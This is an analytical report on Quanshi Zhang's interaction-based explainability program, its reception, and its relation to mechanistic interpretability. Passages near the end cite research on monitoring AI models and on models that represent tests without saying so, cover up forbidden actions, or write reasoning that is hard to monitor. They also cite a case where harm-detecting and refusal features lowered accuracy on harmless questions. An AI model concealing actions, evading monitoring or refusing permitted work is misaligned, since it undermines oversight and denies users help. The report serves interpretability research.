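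Some papers that the program relies on appear in dblp only as preprints, which are posted without peer review. They include Li and Zhang's 2023 technical note setting out the AND–OR method and the 2024 paper that first described the two phases of training. Accepted papers partly compensate for this. Chen and colleagues used the AND–OR split in their ICLR paper on shared interactions, and Ren and colleagues started from the preprint's observation and checked the two-phase pattern on several networks in their NeurIPS paper.

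Other preprints took more than a year to reach a conference. The paper that introduced Harsanyi's formula went online in November 2021 and appeared at CVPR in 2023. A study of importance scores for groups of variables went online in September 2023 and appeared at ICML in 2025. Other conferences may have rejected these papers first, or the authors may have submitted them late.

The title of the sparsity proof referred to the emergence of "sparse symbolic concepts in AI models" in the May 2023 preprint, but to "sparse interaction primitives in DNNs" in the ICLR version. In the published abstract, Ren and colleagues still mention symbolic concepts but add that these are, more precisely, "sparse primitive inference patterns". The new title fits the evidence better, since sparse interactions need not be concepts. The referees may have asked for the change, but we can't tell from the titles alone.

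### What acceptance certifies

ICLR publishes referees' reports on the website OpenReview, including those on rejected papers, and NeurIPS publishes them for the papers it accepts. This section lacks the referees' scores and objections and the group's replies for the sparsity proof and the training-dynamics paper because their OpenReview pages would not open. It also lacks any record of rejected submissions.

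As of 28 January 2026, Paper Copilot's *iclr 2026 statistics* listed 19,814 submissions to the conference as a whole and 5,340 acceptances, or 27 per cent. Authors withdrew 5,134 papers, and the organizers rejected another 907 without full review. The acceptance rate among the remaining papers was therefore about 39 per cent.

Referees' average scores ranged from 2.50 to 8.50 for accepted papers and from 1.00 to 7.00 for rejected ones. Accepted papers had a higher mean, 5.39 against 3.96, but some scored well below papers that were rejected, so a single acceptance is an unreliable sign of quality. The program's roughly 20 acceptances are stronger evidence, because luck alone is unlikely to explain so many.

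In its retrospective on the 2026 review process, ICLR (2026) describes an automated search for references to papers that don't exist. The search raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people looked at every paper with a flagged reference. ICLR rejected papers confirmed to contain invented references. The check did not assess whether a paper's sources supported its claims.

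Referees normally judge an argument from the paper without repeating the experiments. They can miss small mistakes, such as the harmless arithmetic slip in the sparsity proof's worked example. More seriously, Ren and colleagues present their three conditions in the published abstract as enough for sparsity, without mentioning that the theorem's bound also depends on cancellation.

Accepted papers also differ on what the exact match proves. Chen and colleagues wrote in their ICLR 2024 paper that it isn't the ultimate guarantee of faithfulness. Two years later, ICML accepted *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, which argues from the exact match that interactions are "the detailed inference patterns that constitute the LLM's internal logic". Since both papers passed peer review, acceptance is no reason to prefer either position.

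A successful replication by an outside team would be better evidence than another accepted paper. Li and Zhang made replication easier by releasing the code for their 2023 test of recurrence and consistency.

### Who cites the program

dblp doesn't count citations, and without dated figures from a citation index, the influence of the main papers remains unmeasured here. A raw total could also mislead, because the group often cites itself. In their fine-tuning study, Zhang and colleagues refer to "a large body of work" that uses interactions to study how networks reach their outputs. They cite five papers for this, and Zhang is a co-author of all five. He is also a co-author of at least 11 works in the full reference list. Self-citation on this scale is common when a group builds on its own method, but these papers don't amount to independent support.

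The same reference list includes three papers by the Berkeley researchers, which Zhang and colleagues cite for their faster algorithms. The Shanghai group clearly follows the work at Berkeley, but it is less clear whether the Berkeley researchers follow the Shanghai group's work.

Six works on interactions or symbolic explanations give some idea of how other researchers treat the program:

- the Berkeley paper on the sparse Möbius transform by Kang and colleagues;
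- a method for attaching importance to logical formulas, described by Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Symbolic XAI*;
- the survey of additive models and Shapley values by Enouen and Liu;
- a review of symbolic explanations from July 2026 by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, in *Symbols and Neurons*;
- slides from a seminar in Seoul on the sparsity proof by Ren and colleagues;
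- the study of prompt sensitivity accepted by ICML.

| Work | Country | Use of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | United States | None in the overview of earlier work |
| Schnake and colleagues | Germany | Describes results and points out a limitation |
| Enouen and Liu | United States | None in the introduction and map of the field |
| Stan and colleagues | Italy | None in the introduction |
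| Seoul seminar on Ren and colleagues | South Korea | Explains a claim |
| *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* | China | Applies the method |

These works cover topics close to the program's and are not a random sample, so they can't show how often researchers in each country cite the program. None of them was designed to test the program's claims by repeating its experiments.

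The Berkeley paper by Kang and colleagues comes closest to such a test, though they don't present it as one. Their overview of earlier research covers sparse Fourier transforms, pooled blood tests and several indices derived from Shapley values. It omits the program's findings, including the measurements of sparsity that Li and Zhang had published a year earlier. Kang and colleagues support their assumption of sparsity with their own calculations and suggest further research on it. Their evidence is more useful as a check because they did not build on the program's results.

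Enouen and Liu group the classical methods of the field into three "pillars", based on additive models, decision trees and comparison with similar examples. Zhang's program would fit best under the additive pillar, which also includes Shapley values. Enouen and Liu don't name any of the program's papers in their introduction or map of the field, although this is only weak evidence that the long survey's full bibliography omits them. The "Zhang et al." from 2021 that they cite is a general survey of interpretability by Yu Zhang, Peter Tiňo and colleagues, so a search by surname would overstate the program's influence.

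Stan and colleagues started with about 50,000 records and selected 273 studies published between January 2017 and June 2025. They classified 79 as extracting symbolic knowledge from a trained network, 71 as adding such knowledge during training, and 123 as hybrids. Papers by Zhang's group might belong in the first category, since the group calls its interactions symbolic. But an interaction is a number that raises or lowers a score, while most of the explanations in the review are sets of rules or decision trees, which state conditions for an output.

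In their review, Stan and colleagues found that studies evaluate their explanations in many different ways and that few test them on people. Both general criticisms apply by extension to the program. Its legal study used experts only to choose and sort phrases. A user study would test whether a list of interactions helps a lawyer notice a bad judgment.

### An objection from Berlin

The paper by Schnake and colleagues, most of whom work at research institutions in Berlin, engages with the program more directly than the other works in the sample. They summarize its division of a network's output into AND and OR effects, and mention two uses of these effects: choosing baseline values and studying how well networks generalize. They object that AND and OR are not "functionally complete", meaning that the two together can't express every logical relationship. In particular, neither can express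 the absence of a word. Their own method uses AND and NOT, which together can express any logical formula.

The method starts with a number for each set of input variables and scores a formula by adding the numbers of all the sets for which the formula is true. These numbers can be the AND interactions from the three-word example used to introduce Zhang's program. The formula "word 1 and word 2" is true for the set of words 1 and 2 and for the set of all three words, so it scores 2 + 0 = 2. The formula "word 1 without word 2" is true for word 1 alone and for the set of words 1 and 3, so it scores 1 + 0 = 1.

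The objection is correct about individual interactions but is weaker against a complete list, because the program allows negative effects. Suppose "good" raises a score by 2 unless "not" is also visible. The AND interactions are 2 for "good" and −2 for the pair, and together they reproduce the score in all four cases. The formula "good without not" describes the same behaviour in one step. The Berlin method can therefore make a pattern easier to read, but the program's list already contains the information.

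Its examples also provide some outside evidence that combinations of inputs matter. For the sentence "That was not bad", a conventional importance map highlighted both "not" and "bad", but Schnake and colleagues found that the two words mattered jointly and that each had little effect without the other. In a network that recognized facial expressions, however, the mouth alone mattered more than its combination with the eyes.

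The research institute BIFOLD, where most of the team works, announced the method's publication in the journal *Information Fusion*. BIFOLD's *Towards understanding the logical reasoning of AI models* contrasts the method with sets of "IF… THEN" rules that imitate a network's decisions without revealing how it works. The article doesn't mention Zhang's program, but the criticism applies to it by extension, since interactions are calculated from a network's scores rather than its internal workings.

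The Berlin method can avoid this problem when it computes its numbers with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network's connections. But Schnake and colleagues also allow users to compute the numbers by masking the input, and then their formulas have the same limitation as Zhang's interactions.

### Talks and workshops

In April 2025, FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that works on AI safety, published a short talk on interactions by Huiqi Deng. Although she was then an assistant professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, Deng described the findings as those of "our group". She had been a postdoctoral fellow at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, according to her homepage. She has continued to work with Zhang, including on a study of pairwise interactions posted that December (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The talk brought the program to an audience interested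 in AI safety, but it was not an outside assessment.

Deng began cautiously, saying that interactions address "to some extent" both doubts about whether explanations are reliable and the failure of explanations to help developers fix networks. She ended with a stronger claim, that interactions give a more faithful and comprehensive explanation and make it possible to debug and optimize networks. Zhou and colleagues were more reserved in their article that year, writing that it was still unclear how to use interactions to improve a network. The published transcript includes no questions from the audience.

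One of her examples was the interaction between "never", "fails" and "impress", the same words Kang and colleagues had used in their running example a year earlier. This may be a coincidence, but it fits with the Shanghai group's later citations of the Berkeley work.

On 30 April 2026, a year after the talk, a member of Seoul National University's IDEA Lab presented the sparsity proof in a paper-review session. These sessions are presentations to colleagues, not peer review for publication. The slides list eight of the program's papers, from the first measure in 2020 to HarsanyiNet, and sort them into mathematical foundations, studies of how networks behave, applications and new architectures.

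The presenter said that sparsity matters because it lets researchers interpret the remaining effects as "symbolic primitives". The slides list sparsity, universal matching and recurrence across inputs as the requirements for calling interactions faithful concepts. Unlike the published abstract, they state that the bound holds only if positive and negative effects don't fully cancel. They contain no criticism of the proof. The session shows that at least one laboratory outside China studied the program in detail, but nothing in the slides suggests contact with Zhang's group.

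Zhang also had contacts abroad before most of the interaction papers appeared. dblp lists him as a co-editor, with Lixin Fan and Bolei Zhou, of the proceedings of a 2019 AAAI workshop on interpreting deep networks. In 2021 he co-edited the proceedings of an ICML workshop on the foundations, criticism and applications of explainable AI. His co-editors included Ying Nian Wu, a statistician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who has written several papers with him. The program therefore developed in contact with Western researchers, though few of them have examined its claims in print.

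### Applications

The study of prompt sensitivity is the largest application of the method in the sample. Five researchers at Tongji University in Shanghai applied the method to 50 openly available language models. The corresponding author, Wen Shen, also co-wrote the sparsity proof, so the study is only partly independent.

The team asked why language models sometimes change their answers when the wording or layout of a prompt changes in a way that shouldn't matter. In one example, a model had to choose which of four animals does not lay eggs. When the heading "Answers" became "ANSWERS", the model switched from the correct option, dogs, to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

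To measure such changes, the team compares an interaction's effect under one prompt, a, with its effect under the other, b:

$$\frac{|a-b|}{(|a|+|b|)/2}.$$

The result is 0 if the effect stays the same and 2 if it changes sign. For the two interactions above, it is about 0.03 and 2. A model's overall score is the average over interactions salient under at least one of the prompts, and then over many questions and pairs of prompts. The measure treats every change of sign alike, however small the effects, so an interaction that goes from 0.11 to −0.01 scores 2, while one that halves from 1 to 0.5 scores only 0.67.

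When a model's answer changed, about half of its salient interactions changed sign, and only 2.7 to 6.8 per cent stayed roughly the same. Most were also unstable when the answer did not change. Sensitivity was lower with supervised fine-tuning, a larger model, a few worked examples in the prompt, or a dense design, in which every part of the model processes every word. All four factors mainly stabilized interactions among few variables, which were already more stable than those among many.

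Some of the measured instability may come from the method rather than the models. Chen and colleagues found that two extractions from the same text can differ widely. High-order interactions also amplify small errors, which could make them look more sensitive to the prompt. Comparing two extractions from an identical prompt would show how much change to expect from these sources alone. The differences between models are more convincing than the absolute figures, because this problem should affect all the models similarly.

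There is much less evidence of commercial use. In their fine-tuning study, Zhang and colleagues write that faster algorithms and engineering techniques have made interactions increasingly practical for debugging networks in industry. They cite the website of SymTrustAI, a platform that the reference describes as "the world's first verifiable AI mechanistic diagnostic platform". This is the company's own claim, and the word "mechanistic" could mislead readers, because the program is not a form of mechanistic interpretability. A website can show that a product is on offer, but the claim about debugging needs a case in which interactions revealed a fault and fixing it improved the network.

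The fine-tuning study has a clearer link to industry. Three of its six authors list the company UniDT as an affiliation, and two of them, Hua Cai and Qing Xu, also co-wrote the paper that introduced the legal training data used in the study. UniDT's involvement is some evidence of commercial interest in this research, but it doesn't show that anyone uses interactions to maintain a working product.

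## Explanations for the limited engagement of mechanistic interpretability researchers

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have teams that explain networks by studying their activations and weights. Zhang claims that his program extracts a network's inference patterns, which would seem relevant to their work. The bibliography of one large review suggests that such researchers have paid the program little attention, but one bibliography is weak evidence about a whole field.

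*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists the questions that the field has yet to answer. Its 29 authors include researchers from both companies, MIT and Harvard. In its alphabetical bibliography, the entries from Chughtai to Srivastava and from Tenney to Zou include no paper by Zhang's group. Any paper with Deng, Li, Lou, Ren, Shen, Zhang or Zhou as first author would fall in those ranges, and such papers report most of the program's main results. A paper led by Lu Chen or Xu Cheng would be listed before Chughtai, so the bibliography could still include one.

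The same entries do include research on interactions by other groups: two papers by Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues on calculating Shapley interactions, one by Janizek and colleagues on measuring interactions in deep networks, and one by Tsang and colleagues on detecting interactions from a network's weights. Sharkey and colleagues therefore knew of this kind of research.

They also mention nine other recent reviews of mechanistic interpretability and related topics, any of which might cite the program. No systematic search has shown that the program is absent from the laboratories' research pages, or from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where safety researchers post essays and early results. No mechanistic researcher appears to have given a reason for not engaging with the program, so the explanations below are inferences.

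### Why safety teams look inside the network

Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability research by its aim. Some researchers design models to be understandable from the start. Others ask why a model made a particular decision, using methods such as Shapley values and input masking. Mechanistic researchers ask how a model solves a general class of problems, so that they can predict its behaviour on new inputs, monitor it for signs of danger, and change it.

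Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) includes a preliminary experiment that illustrates the practical difference. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a test with two possible answers per question. Accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when the researchers put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. They traced the drop to attention, the mechanism that controls how much each earlier part of the text contributes to the next word. Features that detect harm and features linked to refusal together reduced attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

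Zhang's method would probably find a strong negative interaction between the harmful statement and the correct option. This would reasonably explain what in the prompt led to the wrong answer, but a developer couldn't tell from it which part of the model to adjust. The method also couldn't distinguish a model that no longer represents the right answer from one that represents it but outputs the other letter, since both could return the same scores on every masked prompt.

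Some internal states may not affect the output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe another copy's activations in words, and a third copy to rebuild the activations from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without saying so. Masking could reveal this only if the words that hinted at a test also changed the output score, because otherwise every interaction involving them would be zero.

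In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic now wants more tools of this kind. The team's long-term aim had been to break networks into interpretable components and describe how these work together. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misalignment that a model doesn't express in words. One reason is that reading a model's output may become a less reliable check. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

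Anthropic's approach is to inspect activations directly. The model already computes them, so a monitor can read them while the model runs. Computing interactions requires many extra runs of the model, which rules them out for monitoring at scale.

Another part of the new agenda is closer to Zhang's program. Anthropic's team investigates incidents, such as models' attempts to cover up forbidden actions. According to Lindsey, these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" or which contextual factors drove its decisions. Contextual factors are parts of the input, so interactions could help identify them, much as the program's legal study linked a verdict of robbery to the victim's occupation.

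### What the program can say in reply

Mechanistic interpretability researchers have no agreed definition of the features they look for. Sharkey and colleagues concede that current methods for decomposing networks lack solid theoretical foundations. An AND interaction, by contrast, has an exact formula, and two analysts who choose the same input variables, baseline and output score will get the same list of interactions.

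Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many seem to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features. Sharkey and colleagues list several problems with this approach. The rewritten activations differ considerably from the originals, and nobody knows what the errors contain. It is also unclear whether sparsity is a good stand-in for interpretability, and this doubt applies equally to Zhang's program.

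Some researchers now dispute the premise, and if they are right, many others have spent years studying the wrong units. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were interpretable in InceptionV1, the image network behind much of that evidence, but 99 to 100 per cent were with ordinary improvements in architecture and no change in size or training data. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) makes a similar case for language models, although Cammarata is a co-author and all of them work at the same company, Goodfire.

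Larger units are no better defined. A circuit is a group of internal components that perform a task together. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that theories about how circuits form give very different predictions depending on how one defines a circuit, and calls for a clearer account of what computation in a network consists of. The essay is a pseudonymous forum post, but Sharkey and colleagues also treat how to divide networks into parts as an open question.

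The program's reply is therefore fair about definitions but less convincing about completeness, the requirement that an explanation leave nothing out. A full list of neuron activations also reproduces a network's output exactly, but is as unreadable as a full list of interactions. Both approaches lose exactness when they shorten the list. Even a good fit to masked inputs doesn't mean that the network contains parts that match the interactions, as the example of the squared count of visible words showed.

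Mechanistic researchers can also test a claim without agreeing on what a feature is. When suppressing one refusal feature restores most of the lost accuracy, this is evidence that the feature matters. Such tests have pitfalls, however. Sharkey and colleagues report that circuits often reproduce a network's behaviour poorly and that researchers struggle to tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one.

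### Different questions, or the same ones?

The difference in subject is probably the main reason for the lack of engagement, because a team that wants to monitor or edit activations would see little use for a list of effects among words. But the program's claims about learning and generalization overlap with several of the open questions in the 2025 review.

| Open question for mechanistic researchers | Related work in Zhang's program |
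|---|---|
| Which parts of a network generalize, and which memorize? | Comparison of a model's interactions with and without a premise |
| How do mechanisms change during training? | The two phases in which networks gain and lose interactions |
| What does fine-tuning change? | Interactions removed, preserved and added |
| Do different networks learn the same features? | Interactions that several networks share |
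| How can attribution capture more than first-order effects? | AND and OR interactions |

Most of these questions concern the internal parts of networks, so the program's results don't answer them as the review frames them. But the results could suggest where to look. If networks lose complex interactions early in training and gain new ones as they start to over-fit, a mechanistic researcher could look for an internal change at the same point. This overlap makes it less plausible that subject matter alone explains the program's absence.

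### Other possible reasons

The limited engagement may be partly due to the number of new explainability methods being published. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2023 and 2024. The model's answers matched the researchers' in 22 of 25 checks, and it classified 77 per cent of the papers, or about 475, as proposing new methods. Most of these can't have received much attention from researchers in neighbouring fields, so the limited engagement with Zhang's program may be ordinary.

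Mechanistic researchers may also have lost patience with anything related to Shapley values. Sharkey and colleagues warn that attribution methods can mislead users and be manipulated. They cite a paper on fooling LIME and a popular Shapley tool, as well as Hooker and Mentch's work on impossible inputs. A reader who already distrusts these methods might see the program's formulas and stop reading.

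However, the same bibliography includes recent work on Shapley interactions and a method that uses Shapley values to score neurons. Moshkovitz and colleagues also found that 18 per cent of explainability papers were about feature attribution, compared with 19 per cent about mechanistic interpretability. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 70.6 per cent had used feature attribution. Disillusion with Shapley values may have put off some individuals, but the wider field still uses them.

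A more practical obstacle is that the program's method is limited to about ten variables, which makes it hard for mechanistic researchers to use. If an agent's log runs to 20,000 words, for example, each of ten equal variables covers 2,000 words, which is too coarse to explain most incidents. Small experiments don't put mechanistic researchers off in general, however, since they have often worked on small problems themselves. One of their best-known results explains how a small network adds numbers in modular arithmetic, where totals wrap around as on a clock. Sharkey and colleagues call the habit of studying tasks and models that are easy to explain "streetlight interpretability".

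Publication habits may also have limited engagement. The review by Sharkey and colleagues cites at least 25 posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, so a group that publishes only papers misses one of the places where mechanistic researchers exchange ideas. Language is a less likely barrier, because the program's main papers are in English and appeared at conferences that mechanistic researchers also use. The program had some visibility in the field, since FAR.AI, which published Deng's talk, is the affiliation of Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who co-wrote the review.

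Terminology could be a bigger problem than the language barrier. A mechanistic researcher who reads that a network "encodes" an interaction will expect to find it in the activations, and may well feel misled to learn that the word refers only to how the network's output scores change when parts of the input are masked.

The program's paper titles use ambitious phrases such as "proving the emergence" and "first principles", which could put off a field that increasingly judges methods by results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and six colleagues, describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from ambitious reverse engineering to solving practical problems directly. A theory of symbolic primitives has less appeal for a team with those priorities.

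But bold claims don't normally prevent engagement, and they tend to attract rebuttals. Cammarata writes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, a claim at least as ambitious as Zhang's, although he calls his essay a working hypothesis. If the program's wording did put people off, there is no published evidence of it and no good way to check.

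The lack of independent replication gives outsiders a reason to wait, since researchers with limited time may prefer a method that several groups have tested. But limited engagement also contributes to the lack of replication, because researchers don't replicate work they have decided to ignore, even when the code is available, as it is for Li and Zhang's test of recurrence.

Ease of use probably matters more than proof. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 52.9 per cent of respondents chose an explanation method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29.4 per cent mentioned rigorous research behind it. Butler and colleagues at Berkeley have added their interaction algorithms to SHAP-IQ, a popular software package, and this may help the study of interactions more than another theorem would.

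### Interactions between parts of a network

In their April 2026 article, Butler and colleagues at Berkeley also apply the same search to components inside a model, which could connect the two fields. The variables are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and the researchers remove heads instead of masking words. They cite the review by Sharkey and colleagues as an example of mechanistic interpretability but don't mention Zhang's group.

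Suppose, for example, that a model scores 4 on a task when either or both of attention heads A and B are active, and 0 when neither is. A researcher who removes one head at a time will see no change and may conclude that neither matters. A single OR interaction of 4 would show that either head is enough, as one did for the words "boring" and "disappointing".

This kind of redundancy is a problem for mechanistic researchers. Sharkey and colleagues ask how to distinguish a true causal path from the "Hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate for a removed part. Removing components in combination is a natural way to detect this compensation, and the program's OR interactions would be a compact way to record it.

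Butler and colleagues tested their approach on exam questions about American history. Using the interactions to decide which heads to remove worked better than competing methods, and the smaller model sometimes did better on the questions than the full one. Heads contributed largely independently in the early layers, but interactions became more important in later layers, mostly among heads in the same layer. If this pattern holds for other tasks, removing one head at a time would be a reasonable test in early layers but misleading in later ones.

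So far, this analysis covers only one subject. It also shares two problems with word masking: researchers must choose what to substitute for a missing head's output, and the network may be responding to signals it never received in training. The interactions show which heads matter together, but researchers still need to look more closely at the heads' activations to find out what they compute.

Researchers could make a more direct link by measuring interactions between words while changing something inside the model. Anthropic's questions about harmful intent would suit this well because each prompt has four natural parts: the harmful statement, the question and the two options. Researchers could calculate the interactions among these parts, suppress the refusal feature, and recalculate. If the interaction between the harmful statement and the correct option disappeared while the others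 stayed much the same, that would be good evidence that the refusal feature produces that interaction. Four parts require 16 masked versions of each prompt, so testing all 129 questions with and without suppression would take 4,128 runs.
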